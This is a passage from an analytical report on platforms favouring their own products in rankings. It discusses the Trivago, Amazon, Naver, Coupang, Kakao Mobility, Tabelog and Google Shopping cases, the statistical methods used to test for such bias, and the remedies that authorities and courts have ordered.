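The regulator's public account was less careful than the court's. After the first judgment, its chair, Rod Sims, said the rankings "were based primarily on" who was willing to pay Trivago the most, according to the ACCC's *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*. That matches Bajanov's analysis of the winning offers, but the court had not made so strong a claim.

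### The penalty

In April 2022 the Federal Court of Australia ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million, for reasons given in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. Between December 2016 and September 2019, users clicked about 57 million times on top offers that were not the cheapest for the hotel. From the available booking data, the two sides estimated that users had paid about A$37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost, or about A$30 million more after allowing for cancelled bookings.

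Trivago earned about A$92 million from those clicks. If the users had clicked on the cheapest offers instead, it would have earned at least A$53 million less. Trivago replied that its profit margin was only 3.25%, so its gain from the extra revenue was about A$1.7 million. The judge considered both figures relevant.

The A$53 million is also evidence of the ranking's effective objective, and it doesn't depend on either expert's method. It is the difference between what the system earned and what it would have earned if users had chosen the cheapest offer, which is roughly what the advertisements had promised to help them find. That difference made up more than half the revenue from these clicks. It doesn't prove that anyone designed the algorithm to mislead, and the judge made no finding about what Trivago's senior managers had known or intended.

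The court also issued a five-year injunction that forbids Trivago from presenting a top offer as the cheapest, or as better in some other way, when it is neither. The order does not mention payments per click or specify how Trivago must rank hotel offers, so the company could comply by changing its algorithm or by changing what it tells users.

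## What tests of the results can prove

In the Trivago appeal, the Australian judges accepted that a court can infer how an algorithm works from its outputs. Anyone can collect outputs by running searches and recording the results, without legal power to demand documents or weights. It is harder to work out what the results would have looked like if the platform had favoured nobody.

### The matched comparison

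The usual method is to compare the platform's own offers with rivals' offers that have the same measured qualities. Exact matches are rare, so researchers mostly use a regression. It estimates how far each quality moves an offer up or down, and then whether ownership moves it any further. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, used an equation that in simplified form looks like this:

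rank = *α* × own + *β*₁ × price + *β*₂ × stars + … + *μ* + *ε*

"Own" is 1 for Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, and 0 for all others. Each *β* is the effect of one quality. *μ* gives every search its own baseline, so the regression compares a kettle only with other results from the same search, on the same site and date. *ε* captures everything else. Position 1 is the top of the page, so a negative *α* means that Amazon's products rank higher than similar products from other brands.

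Waldfogel estimated *α* at −24.3, which means that Amazon's products appeared on average about 24 places higher than their price, star rating, number of ratings, Prime eligibility and advertising would predict. Waldfogel calls this a "rank differential" rather than a bias, because *α* measures bias only if the equation includes everything that ought to affect the ranking.

For the Buy Box, the left-hand side becomes the chance of winning, because an offer either wins or loses. The ownership coefficient then measures how much better the platform's odds are than those of a seller with an equal offer.

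### Amazon's win rates against equal offers

The European Commission already knew that Amazon Retail won the Buy Box in at least 80% of visits where it had competition. It then looked at cases where a competing offer could match Amazon's on price, seller rating and delivery speed, and found that Amazon Retail still won more than 80–90% of the time (the published decision gives ranges to protect confidential data). This was true even against sellers who used Amazon's warehouses and were eligible for Prime, so better logistics can't be the whole explanation.

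The Commission found a similar gap between outside sellers. When an offer that Amazon fulfilled competed with one that the seller shipped, the Amazon-fulfilled offer's share of the Buy Box ranged from 80–90% to 90–100%, and the other offer's share ranged from 0–10% to 10–20%. The gap again held at the same price, rating and delivery speed, and the trends were similar on all of Amazon's European sites.

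If Amazon had chosen at random between two equal offers, each would have won about half the time. But a high win rate among equal offers doesn't measure how strong the preference is. A rule that used ownership only to break ties would give Amazon every tie, but a rival could still win by cutting its price by a cent.

*Steering in One Click* (Raval, 2022) estimated how strongly Amazon's algorithm preferred Amazon Retail's offers, expressed as a difference in price. The data covered 833,667 products on sale in the US, the UK, Germany and France in the winter of 2020–21. Raval's model predicted which offer the algorithm would choose from each offer's price and availability, who sold and shipped it, and the seller's ratings. It was right for 80% of the products with more than one offer. The algorithm treated an outside seller with a perfect record who used Amazon's warehouses as if its price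 were 16% higher than Amazon Retail's. If the same seller shipped its own goods, the difference was 46%.

The 46% figure probably overstates favouritism, because Raval had no data on shipping times and customers value fast delivery. The "perfect" seller, with a 100% rating from a million customers, is also largely hypothetical, because only eight US sellers had more than a million ratings.

Raval also simulated what would happen without these preferences, keeping prices and offers the same. Removing Amazon Retail's advantage over perfect sellers who used Amazon's warehouses reduced its share of the Buy Box by half a percentage point. Also removing its advantage over perfect sellers who shipped their own goods brought the total reduction to 7.2 points. The first reduction may be so small partly because the typical product in most categories had only one offer, so no other offer could win the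 Buy Box.

### When a real difference looks like bias

Matching offers on price, rating and delivery leaves out other things customers may care about, such as easy returns or trust in the seller. If Amazon is better at these, a ranking designed only to serve customers would put Amazon's offers first, and the regression would show an ownership effect even without favouritism.

The size of the error depends on how much the missing quality matters and how unevenly it is distributed. Suppose that easy returns are worth six places in the ranking. Among products with the same measured qualities, 70% of Amazon's have them and 20% of its rivals' do. The regression would then show a false advantage for Amazon of three places:

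6 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 3

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, show how much the estimate can change when researchers account for other differences between products. They recorded searches by 184 US shoppers who had installed a browser extension. Within a search, Amazon's brands appeared 6.16 places higher than other products. The gap fell to 3.84 places once they accounted for price, reviews, delivery, availability and relevance to the search term. They also added an indicator for 86 major brands, in case shoppers just like familiar names, but the result hardly changed. They could not observe how often people clicked on or bought each product, and acknowledge that these rates might justify the remaining gap.

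Researchers can also ask customers what they prefer. *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces* (2024) studied 60 products for which a seller linked to Amazon had won the Buy Box without having the lowest price. Respondents saw four offers for each product, with the price, seller ratings and delivery option. They chose the linked seller's offer first in 31% of 3,000 evaluations, not much more than the 25% expected from random choice. This is evidence against the idea that customers wanted the offer Amazon picked, though the respondents weren't spending their own money.

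Lee and Musolff, by contrast, built a model of demand on Amazon and concluded that the Buy Box's tilt towards Amazon largely reflects customers' legitimate preferences, according to Dendorfer and Seibel's *What's In the Box?* (2025). But Jürgensmeier and Skiera surveyed 300 British online shoppers for *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023), and only 9% said that the seller's identity, apart from its reviews, influenced their choices. People may not know what influences them, so the survey doesn't settle the matter.

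### When matching hides the bias

Matching on more qualities can hide a real bias if the platform controls how it measures them. For example, the Commission suspected Amazon of pushing the promised delivery date back further for independent sellers.

Suppose Amazon and an independent seller both deliver in two days, but the site promises two days for Amazon's parcel and three for the other seller's. Each extra promised day lowers an offer's rank by five places. A regression that includes the promised delivery time will show the five-place gap as an effect of slower delivery, and no effect of Amazon's ownership. A regression that includes the actual delivery time instead would show a five-place advantage for Amazon.

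The Commission's own comparison may have this problem. If it measured delivery speed by promised dates, some of the independent sellers it treated as equal were really faster than Amazon, and the win rates understate their disadvantage. The win rates would also understate it if the Commission used the 100% seller rating that Amazon assumed for itself. The Commission found that independent sellers were not allowed to offer same-day or next-day delivery, so there were no equivalent independent offers to compare with Amazon's fastest ones.

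These errors would all make Amazon look fairer than it was, so they don't weaken the Commission's case. They would matter much more in a study that found no bias.

A researcher therefore has to decide whether each signal describes the offer or the platform's treatment of it. Many signals do both. Prime eligibility usually means faster delivery, but Amazon also decides who qualifies. Leaving eligibility out of the regression may make a real difference in speed look like bias, while including it may hide the effect of an unfair eligibility rule. An authority can avoid this problem by obtaining delivery records from the carriers. Outside researchers usually can't, but they can run the regression both ways and report how much the result changes.

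### What happens when a result moves

Clicks and sales are imperfect measures of what customers want because they also depend on where the platform puts a product. In the Google Shopping investigation, the European Commission reported that on desktop computers, the ten results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary search results. The top result received about 35%, while the first result on page two received about 1%.

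The Commission's better evidence that position affects clicks came from moving a result without changing it. When the first result moved down to third place, it lost about half its clicks. It was just as relevant as before, so the drop had to come from its position. The effects were even stronger on mobile phones, where the screen is smaller. The high share of clicks that top results get doesn't prove that position matters, because a good search engine puts the most relevant results at the top and people would click on them anyway.

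Moving a result up or down the page shows how much a high position is worth, but not whether the firm awarded it fairly. The Commission needed its evidence of unequal treatment to determine that.

The experiment also shows why sales are a risky control in a matched comparison. A product that Amazon ranked high last month will have sold more because of that ranking. A regression that controls for sales may then attribute this month's high position to popularity that favouritism helped to create.

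Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) call a ranking biased if a different order could have made buyers or sellers better off without making the other side worse off. This definition leads to an outcome-based test, which compares how well products sell from the same position. If the platform's own products sell less in third place than other products do in third place, the platform probably ranked its own products too high.

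This test doesn't require the researcher to measure every quality that the ranking takes into account. But it does require sales data, which platforms rarely share. The researcher also has to isolate the sales that the position caused, because someone who always buys the same batteries will find them wherever they appear on the page. An authority that can demand sales records and order an experiment is much better equipped to run this test than an academic is.

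### Independent audits of Amazon

The early audits mostly compared prices. In 2016, ProPublica followed 250 frequently purchased products for several weeks and found, as Raval recounts, that Amazon or sellers using its warehouses won the Buy Box over cheaper offers 75% of the time. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) uses a different measure and reports that, in the US and India, Amazon and its special merchants did not have the lowest price in 25% of the Buy Boxes they won. It also notes that customers might prefer those offers for reasons other than price.

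In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation, reported that Amazon's own brands often took the top spot in search results. Jürgensmeier and Skiera object that the analysis did not account for key attributes such as price. Later studies of search results did, but their findings still conflict.

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farronato and colleagues | 228,281 results from 3,019 searches by US shoppers, 2022 | Amazon's brands 3.84 places higher |
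| Waldfogel | 8.2 million listings for 100 search terms on 22 Amazon sites, 2023–24 | Amazon's brands 24 places higher |
| Jürgensmeier and Skiera, same product with different sellers | 445,042 daily observations from Germany, France and the UK | No significant advantage for Amazon in seven of eight samples; 4.9% more visibility in the other |
| Jürgensmeier and Skiera, competing private labels | 592,742 daily observations from the same countries | Amazon Basics 46.0–49.5% less visible |

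Jürgensmeier and Skiera measured a product's visibility across the whole site by adding up its positions for many search terms, giving more weight to popular searches and to positions where people are likely to click. In their first study, they followed the same products as the Buy Box passed between Amazon and outside sellers, and checked whether a product became more visible in search when Amazon held the box. They found almost no sign of this. But the study takes the winner of the Buy Box as given, so it doesn't contradict the Commission's finding about who wins it.

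Jürgensmeier and Skiera's second study is harder to reconcile with Waldfogel's. Part of the difference may come from the comparison group, since they compared Amazon Basics with close substitutes from other private labels, while Waldfogel compared Amazon's brands with everything on the first three pages of results. They also controlled for sales rank, which Waldfogel did not. If Amazon Basics products owe some of their sales to promotion elsewhere on the site, the regression would predict very high search positions for them, and could make them look disadvantaged when they aren't. Leaving out sales risks the opposite error of counting genuine popularity as favouritism.

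Jürgensmeier and Skiera checked their controls against the ranking criteria that Amazon discloses under EU rules and against their consumer survey. This is a sensible way to avoid picking controls arbitrarily, but it also gives the platform some influence over what counts as a legitimate reason for a high rank.

### Comparing the same products under different conditions

Some researchers have looked for cases where the platform's treatment changes while the products stay much the same. Waldfogel's weekly estimates put Amazon's advantage at about 30 places until the end of October 2023, when it fell abruptly to about 20. Other major brands' positions did not change. The hidden appeal of Amazon's products is unlikely to have dropped so suddenly, so the change probably came from how Amazon selected or ranked them.

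The EU had designated Amazon a gatekeeper, a platform covered by the DMA, about two months earlier. But Waldfogel found a similar fall outside the EU, and the FTC had sued Amazon in the same month as the designation, so the timing doesn't show whether the designation or the lawsuit prompted the change. The fall also doesn't prove that Amazon's products had ranked ten places too high, since Amazon may have overcorrected. Most of the fall came from a change in which Amazon products appeared, and a given product in a given search lost only about two places.

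Dendorfer and Seibel compared the same 14,610 products on Amazon's US and Canadian sites in early 2025, looking at a box on product pages that recommends a similar item. The box appeared on 29% of US pages for Amazon Basics products but on none of the equivalent Canadian pages. Of the 13,978 products from other brands, 5.6% were recommended in such a box in the US and none were in Canada.

Somewhat different tastes in Canada would be a poor explanation for a complete absence of rival brands. Products from other brands that appeared in the box only in the US had 22% lower sales in Canada, relative to products that appeared in neither country's boxes. This estimate is less certain than the count of boxes because it relies on the rounded sales figures that Amazon displays on some pages. The comparison can show that the two sites treat the same products differently, but not that the US site is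 neutral.

Amazon's stock levels provide another test. Chen and Tsai, whose work Dendorfer and Seibel describe, studied the "Frequently Bought Together" recommendations. When Amazon ran out of stock and so had less to gain from a recommendation, the chance of that recommendation fell by an average of eight percentage points. Researchers have begun to use similar tests on AI search engines. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found the same bias towards popular brands with web search on and off, which suggests that the bias comes at least partly from the underlying model.

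Even a well-established bias need not harm shoppers. For *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) ran a field experiment that hid Amazon's brands from shoppers. They estimated that removing the brands would reduce consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 5.4% in the short run. Moving the brands down the search results to offset possible favouritism brought consumers no gain, because some prefer these products and benefit from finding them near the top. (Farronato and colleagues disclose that Fradkin joined Amazon in August 2025, after the research was complete.) A short-run estimate can't measure what shoppers would lose if rival brands stopped developing new products.

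## Korean and Japanese court challenges to findings of biased ranking

A court may rule for a platform even when a test shows that the platform ranks its own products above similar ones. Judges also consider why the firm changed the ranking and whether the change did harm.

Since 2020 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), South Korea's competition authority, has fined Naver, Coupang and Kakao Mobility for favouring their own products or services. The courts have so far set aside the Naver ruling and cancelled the Kakao Mobility fine. Coupang's appeal was still being argued in June 2026. In Japan, a restaurant chain won damages from the review site Tabelog over a change to its scores, then lost on appeal.

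### Naver Shopping

Naver, a South Korean search company, has run a comparison shopping service, Naver Shopping, since about 2003. In 2012 it opened a marketplace, now called Smart Store, where outside sellers can set up shops. Naver Shopping therefore ranked products from Smart Store alongside those from rival marketplaces.

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) found that Naver changed its ranking algorithm between 2012 and 2020 to favour Smart Store sellers. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, the changes pushed rivals' products down and made Smart Store listings more visible. In October 2020, the KFTC announced a fine of 26.6 billion won (about $18 million) and corrective orders. In a note for the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), Korea described the case as its first enforcement action against self-preferencing by a platform.

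Internal documents showed that Naver had repeatedly studied how changes to the algorithm would affect the visibility of Smart Store products. Market data showed that Smart Store's market share, sales and number of sellers had grown faster than those of rival marketplaces over the same period. In December 2022 the Seoul High Court found this evidence sufficient. It accepted that Naver had also wanted more variety in its results, but thought Naver could have wanted that and still have aimed to favour Smart Store.

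On 16 October 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) set that ruling aside. It agreed that the changes had favored Smart Store sellers over sellers on rival marketplaces. But it found that dominance alone gives no legal basis for requiring a platform to treat other firms' services and its own equally. To prove an abuse of dominance, the KFTC had to show that the changes posed a concrete risk to competition among marketplaces and that Naver had intended to restrict competition.

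Korea's test is harder for the authority to meet than the European one. The authority has to prove intent, though a court can presume it if the authority shows that competition actually suffered. In the Google Shopping case, the General Court held that a bad motive was neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of abuse.

### Growth and harm

The Supreme Court doubted that Smart Store's growth proved harm. Rival marketplaces made a relatively small share of their sales through Naver Shopping, and many of their customers visited them directly. Their sales had risen steadily, they had kept their sellers, and strong new competitors had entered the market.

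Rising sales don't rule out harm, however. Suppose a marketplace has sales of 100, with 90 from direct visitors and 10 through a comparison service. The next year, direct sales grow by 10% to 99, but a ranking change cuts sales through the comparison service to 7. The total still rises to 106, although it might have reached 110 without the change. Nobody can observe that higher figure, so the authority has to estimate it to prove the loss.

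The Supreme Court held that the High Court should have examined whether Naver's Smart Store grew because of the ranking changes, because it competed well, or because the whole market was expanding. The Supreme Court did not calculate the loss or find that it was zero.

### Five changes out of dozens

The Supreme Court was also unconvinced by the evidence of intent. It considered it normal for a search firm to study how a change will affect its results, and thought the aim of increasing variety suggested that Naver may have been competing on quality. (The US Federal Trade Commission had given Google similar credit for variety when it closed its search-bias inquiry in 2013.)

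The KFTC built its case on five algorithm changes that helped Smart Store, out of dozens that Naver made during the period. The court warned that singling out these five could misrepresent Naver's real intentions, because firms improve algorithms by trial and error and some bias along the way is unavoidable.

This is a serious statistical objection. If a firm makes 40 changes without considering its own products, about 20 may still help those products by chance. An authority that picks the five most helpful will then see what looks like a deliberate pattern. It can avoid this mistake by examining all 40.

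Chance is a much weaker explanation when a ranking change explicitly depends on which marketplace lists a product. The High Court had found that Naver adjusted rankings according to whether a product was listed on Smart Store. With such a rule, the authority doesn't need to infer from a pattern that Naver treated its own marketplace differently, but it still needs evidence of why Naver adopted the rule.

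IFLR's *South Korea*, a summary by the law firm that represented Naver, reports that the court found it unlawful to infer intent from the five selected changes. But in the judgment itself, the court only warned of the risk of distortion and sent the question of intent back to the High Court, to be decided in light of the full history of changes. New hearings began there on 30 April 2026, according to Jenny Lee's *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand* (2026).

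### When a ranking deceives users

The KFTC had also accused Naver of deceiving shoppers. Korean law forbids firms from attracting a competitor's customers by making their own products seem markedly better than they are or than the competitor's. The KFTC does not have to show that the firm is dominant, and a risk of misleading people is enough.

The High Court reasoned that people expect a comparison service to rank products by how well they suit the shopper, so a ranking that also depends on which marketplace lists the product is deceptive. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a firm may design its ranking to reflect its own values and business strategy without disclosing them to the public. The design becomes unlawful if it deceives consumers in a way that could interfere with their choices, or if it threatens fair competition.

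Naver had labelled its default order "Naver Shopping ranking" and explained that it combined scores for relevance, popularity and reliability. Shoppers could also sort by price, date or number of reviews. The Supreme Court of Korea concluded that an ordinary shopper would have understood that the default order did not rank products purely on their merits.

This seems to be the weakest part of the judgment. Relevance, popularity and reliability all sound like reasons to trust a product, and the court did not say that Naver mentioned Smart Store in its explanation. A shopper could have read the explanation carefully without learning that the choice of marketplace affected the ranking. But Naver had not made a specific promise that a court could check against the results, as Trivago had with "best price".

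### Naver's video bonus

Three weeks later, the same court decided a smaller case about Naver's video search. From August 2017 to August 2019, Naver's algorithm automatically gave extra points to videos in a section of Naver TV, its own service. The KFTC also objected that Naver had told its own video department more about the redesigned algorithm than it told outside providers. It fined Naver 300 million won, according to Digital Today.

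The High Court had cancelled the fine and rejected the complaint about unequal information, because the KFTC had not shown that Naver used the information to mislead viewers. But it had upheld the finding on the bonus, reasoning that a higher ranking was enough by itself to make viewers think a video was markedly better than it was.

The Supreme Court of Korea (2025) disagreed on the bonus. Naver had given it only to those of its own videos in a section that required an additional internal review. Because that review could indicate quality, the bonus might have benefited viewers. Naver also had no duty to offer other firms' videos the same chance to earn it.

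The court found too little evidence that viewers had been misled. Naver argued that people choose videos by title, thumbnail and content more than by rank. The KFTC had not shown that views of Naver's videos rose markedly compared with views of all videos, or that viewers thought the videos were much better than they were. The court also declined to rely on the European Google Shopping decision because the market, customers and law differed.

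A quality review is a plausible reason for a ranking bonus, but it doesn't show that the reviewed videos were better than outside ones. Naver could have had outside videos reviewed to the same standard, or asked raters to compare the two groups without knowing who had supplied them. The ruling did not require Naver to do either, and the KFTC still had the burden of proving deception.

### Coupang's rankings and employee reviews

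Coupang is a large online retailer that sells its own stock and private brands alongside outside sellers' products. In June 2024 the KFTC found that Coupang had manipulated its search rankings to favour its own products. According to KED Global's *Coupang fined $102 mn for alleged search algorithm manipulation*, the KFTC alleged that this kept at least 64,250 of those products at the top of search results between February 2019 and July 2023.

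The KFTC also found that about 2,000 employees had written around 70,000 reviews of private-brand products. It ordered Coupang to stop both practices and fined the company about 140 billion won. The KFTC later raised the fine to 162.8 billion won after adding further sales to the calculation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Readily Pays 162.8 Billion Won in Penalties*.

Coupang replied that its private brands ranked highly because customers liked them, and that the reviews were lawful marketing that informed customers, according to *Coupang fined 140 billion won for manipulating search results*. The company also compared its rankings to the way a supermarket displays its own brands prominently. Private brands made up only 5% of its sales, so it argued that any effect on the market was small, The Asia Business Daily reported.

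The supermarket comparison is partly fair, since retailers have always decided what to display. But shoppers may read a search ranking as a judgment of which products best match their query, and they are less likely to read a shelf that way. The 5% figure also leaves out products that Coupang buys and resells under other brands, which the KFTC counted.

The KFTC had accused Naver of abusing its dominance and deceiving shoppers, but its case against Coupang relies only on the deception rule. The Supreme Court's reasoning about shoppers is therefore more relevant to Coupang than its reasoning about market harm. If Coupang explained its ranking and offered other ways to sort, it can argue that the same reasoning protects it. At a hearing in June 2026, the KFTC and Coupang disagreed about how to interpret the Naver ruling and whether rankings should reflect business judgment or objective quality,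 according to Wooyoung Lee's *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing* (2026).

The employee reviews may be the KFTC's stronger argument. The Supreme Court allowed Naver to decide how much popularity and reliability should count, but employee reviews add to the evidence of popularity itself. Any shopper who believed the reviews came from independent customers was mistaken about a fact, whatever weight the algorithm gave to reviews. The KFTC would still have to prove that the reviews made the products seem markedly better.

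Prosecutors also indicted Coupang on 1 May 2025 for allegedly manipulating its rankings, following a referral from the KFTC. The Wolters Kluwer review warns that criminal penalties for such conduct could discourage firms from competing, unless the conduct also involves fraud or another independent wrong.

### Taxi dispatch at Kakao Mobility

Kakao Mobility runs South Korea's dominant taxi-hailing app. Both independent drivers and drivers in the company's franchise, Kakao T Blue, can take ordinary calls through it. According to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025), the company had more than 90% of the taxi-hailing app market and about 74% of the franchised taxi market.

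In February 2023 the KFTC found that Kakao Mobility had secretly adjusted its dispatch algorithm to send calls to franchised taxis first, while giving independent drivers the less profitable rides of under one kilometre. It concluded that this had helped the company extend its dominance from taxi calls to taxi franchises. The KFTC ordered changes and imposed a fine that it first announced as 25.7 billion won and later put at 27.1 billion won (about $20 million).

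The dispute centred on the acceptance rate, or how often drivers accept the calls they receive, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Secret Preferential Treatment for Own Employees' at Kakao Mobility*. Kakao Mobility said the KFTC had ignored passengers' convenience.

A hypothetical example shows why both sides had a point. Suppose franchised drivers accept 80% of calls and independent drivers accept 40%. If the app offers a call to one driver at a time, it needs an average of 1.25 offers to get an acceptance from a franchised driver and 2.5 to get one from an independent driver. Favouring drivers with high acceptance rates would shorten the wait for passengers, but it would also send most calls to the company's own franchise.

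Comparing franchised and independent drivers with the same acceptance rate would show whether franchise membership brought a further advantage, but it would not detect bias in how the company measured acceptance. The alleged treatment of short rides is harder to justify by acceptance rates, since passengers on short trips also want a driver who will accept.

The Seoul High Court cancelled the fine and the order on 22 May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*. According to Chambers, the judges found it difficult to conclude that the company had discriminated. The KFTC's case therefore failed on discrimination, whereas in Naver Shopping the Supreme Court agreed that the firm had treated sellers differently. The KFTC has appealed, according to MLex's *Kakao Mobility faces South Korea Supreme Court appeal over self-preferencing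 ruling*.

### Tabelog's lower scores for chains

Tabelog, a Japanese restaurant review site owned by Kakaku.com, uses an algorithm to calculate restaurant scores of up to five stars from users' ratings. In May 2019 Kakaku.com changed the algorithm to deduct points from chain restaurants. Jones Day's *Algorithm change violates Japanese antitrust law* (2022) reports that the scores of the 21 restaurants in KollaBo, a Korean barbecue chain, fell by an average of 0.2 points.

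KollaBo's owner, Hanryumura, sued Kakaku.com in 2020. It claimed that it had lost more than 5,000 customers a month because of the lower scores, and asked for about 639 million yen in damages and an order to stop using the changed algorithm. It alleged that Kakaku.com wanted to push chains into paying higher fees for better positions in search results. The case was not about self-preferencing, because Hanryumura did not accuse Kakaku.com of promoting any restaurants of its own.

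Kakaku.com reportedly disclosed the algorithm to Hanryumura during the proceedings, according to Legal 500, which calls such disclosure uncommon because firms usually resist it fiercely. It is unclear how far the court compelled the company to do so. The court also sealed its judgment, so Chambers' *The Rise of Antitrust Private Enforcement in Japan* had to rely on press reports. Hanryumura may therefore have learned how the scores worked while other restaurants learned little.

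In June 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that Kakaku.com had abused a superior bargaining position by exploiting its power over Hanryumura, a business that depended on it. The court awarded Hanryumura 38.4 million yen (about $286,000), some 6% of what it had asked for. The Japan Times (2022) reported that the court refused to stop Kakaku.com from using the algorithm because consumers might take the change into account when choosing restaurants, so the harm might not continue.

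The Tokyo High Court reversed the award in January 2024. According to Nordot, the court found the change reasonable because Kakaku.com had made it to correct a mismatch between the scores and consumers' perceptions. It also found that the change had a limited effect on competition among restaurants, even though the chain's scores had fallen. Japan's Supreme Court has since unanimously dismissed the chain's appeal, according to Particle News' *Japan's top court rejects appeal in Tabelog ratings dispute*.

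The quality reason decided the appeal, but deducting the same amount from every chain is a crude way to correct scores. Suppose chain restaurants score on average 0.2 points higher than diners think they deserve. Deducting 0.2 from every chain corrects the average, but a chain whose score of 3.4 was already accurate drops to 3.2. The deduction can make the rankings more accurate overall while treating that chain unfairly. The High Court's decision suggests that a firm may make a reasonable correction of this kind even if it lowers some businesses' scores.

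### What an authority has to show

Under the Korean rulings, the authority must prove more than unequal treatment to establish abuse of dominance. It must also show a concrete risk to competition in the market where the rivals operate, and separate the effect of the ranking from other reasons for the firm's growth.

In the Naver case, the KFTC could compare sales made through Naver Shopping with sales to people who visited the marketplaces directly. If the ranking changes caused Smart Store's growth, sales through Naver Shopping should have risen first, soon after each change. Equally fast growth in sales to direct visitors would suggest another cause, although some of those visitors may have first found Smart Store through the rankings.

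To prove intent, the KFTC needs the full record of Naver's ranking changes, including those that hurt Smart Store. Records of changes that Naver tested and rejected would also help. If Naver repeatedly rejected improvements because they would have made Smart Store less visible, its interest in variety would be a less convincing explanation.

A deception case needs evidence of what users understood. In the Naver Video case, showing that the bonus moved videos up the page was not enough. An authority could show two groups of shoppers the same products in different orders and ask both groups to judge the products' quality. It could then tell some of the shoppers how the ranking worked and see whether their choices changed.

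When a firm justifies a ranking change on quality grounds, the authority has to answer with evidence. In the Tabelog case, evidence that diners did not consider chain restaurants overrated would have undermined the reason for the deduction. A competitor's lower position is much weaker evidence, because any improvement to a ranking moves some items down.

Commentators disagree about how much the Naver ruling will limit enforcement. Jenny Lee's *South Korea's top court raises bar for self-preferencing in landmark Naver ruling* (2025) concludes that self-preferencing cases have become much harder to win. Yong Lim, a law professor quoted by Wolters Kluwer, thinks the ruling won't necessarily prevent enforcement, and mainly requires authorities to rely on evidence in each case instead of general claims about market structure.

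The KFTC and South Korean lawmakers criticised the decision, and lawmakers renewed their support for new platform laws, according to MLex's *South Korean lawmakers rally behind platform bills after Supreme Court's Naver ruling*. Legislation could create the duty of equal treatment that the Supreme Court did not find in existing law, much as the Digital Markets Act created one in the EU.

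## Ordering equal treatment and leaving the design to the firm

An authority that finds a ranking biased has to decide how much of the new ranking to design itself. It can specify the signals and the layout, or state a principle, set a deadline and let the firm choose how to comply. The European Commission has left the choice to Google twice, in the Google Shopping case in 2017 and in July 2026, when it ruled against nine of Google's services under the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

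Leaving the design to the firm makes sense because its engineers understand the system far better than the authority does. An order for equal treatment also still applies after they rebuild the page, while an instruction about one box may not. But the firm can pick the method that costs it least, and the two sides may then argue for years over whether it has complied.

### The 2017 order and Google's auction

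The Commission fined Google for favouring its own comparison shopping service and ordered it to give rival services "equal treatment" within 90 days or face further fines (Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn, 2026, *Remedies for Self Preferencing*). According to the Commission's press release at the time, Google had to use the same processes and methods to position and display rivals' services as it used for its own. Google could have met that standard by removing its Shopping Unit, the box of product adverts on the results page, or by giving rivals the same kind of display.

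Google kept the box and let rivals bid for places in it. From September 2017 it ran its European shopping service as a separate unit, which bids in the same auction as its rivals. A merchant who wants an advert in the box has to use a comparison service, either Google's or a rival's, which bids on the merchant's behalf. A shopper who clicks on the advert normally goes straight to the merchant's site. A small link underneath names the comparison service that placed the advert.

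Every service therefore gets the same format on the same terms, but the auction also changed what the rivals were competing for. The Commission's case had been about visits to comparison sites, but the box mostly sends shoppers to merchants. The General Court had a similar concern about the box as it worked before 2017, when a comparison site could appear in it only by acting as an intermediary for merchants, which made the site Google's customer rather than its direct competitor.

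### Why the same bid can have a different cost

Suppose one place in the box is for sale. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid for each click. (Google's real auctions have several places and also consider the quality of each advert.) A merchant will pay €1.00 per click to whichever comparison service gets it the place. Google's shopping unit has running costs of 10 cents per click, so it can bid up to 90 cents without risking a loss. A more efficient rival has costs of 5 cents, so it can bid up to 95 cents.

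The table shows what happens as Google's shopping unit raises its bid while the rival stays at 95 cents. Alphabet owns both the shopping unit and Google's search engine.

| Google unit's bid | Winner and price paid | Rival's profit | Google unit's profit | Alphabet's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.90 | Rival pays €0.90 | €0.05 | €0.00 | €0.90 |
| €0.93 | Rival pays €0.93 | €0.02 | €0.00 | €0.93 |
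| €0.98 | Google unit pays €0.95 | €0.00 | −€0.05 | €0.90 |

With a bid of 98 cents, Google's unit loses 5 cents on every click, but the 95 cents it pays goes to Google's search engine and stays within Alphabet. The group collects €1.00 from the merchant and spends 10 cents on running costs, which leaves 90 cents, the same as if its unit had bid honestly and lost. Overbidding costs Alphabet nothing here, and it takes the click away from the more efficient service. If the unit overbids by less and still loses, the rival pays more and Alphabet earns more.

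Overbidding can still cost Google money. Suppose a second rival bids 94 cents. If Google's unit bids 90 cents, the first rival wins and pays 94 cents, all of it new money for Alphabet. If the unit outbids both rivals, Alphabet earns only 90 cents, so winning costs the group 4 cents a click. Overbidding is therefore most attractive when few rivals can bid close to what Google's unit can.

Running the unit as a separate business is meant to deal with this problem. If the unit has to cover its costs from its own revenue, it can't lose 5 cents on every click for long. But it could lose money on the searches where rivals are strongest and make it back elsewhere. Its profit also depends on how Google divides shared costs, such as engineers and data centres, between the unit and the rest of the company. To rule out overbidding, an authority would need records of individual bids as well as the unit's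 annual accounts.

The auction also reduces rivals' margins when everyone bids honestly. In the first row, the rival keeps 5 cents, equal to its cost advantage over Google's unit. A rival with the same costs as Google's unit would keep nothing after costs, and the rest of the merchant's payment would go to Google's search engine. Ordinary search results had sent visitors to comparison sites for free.

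### Did the 2017 remedy work?

Google's main evidence that its changes work is how many services take part. According to PYMNTS, a spokesperson said that the number of comparison sites using the Shopping Unit had grown from seven to 1,550, and that the changes were working well "with no intervention from the European Commission".

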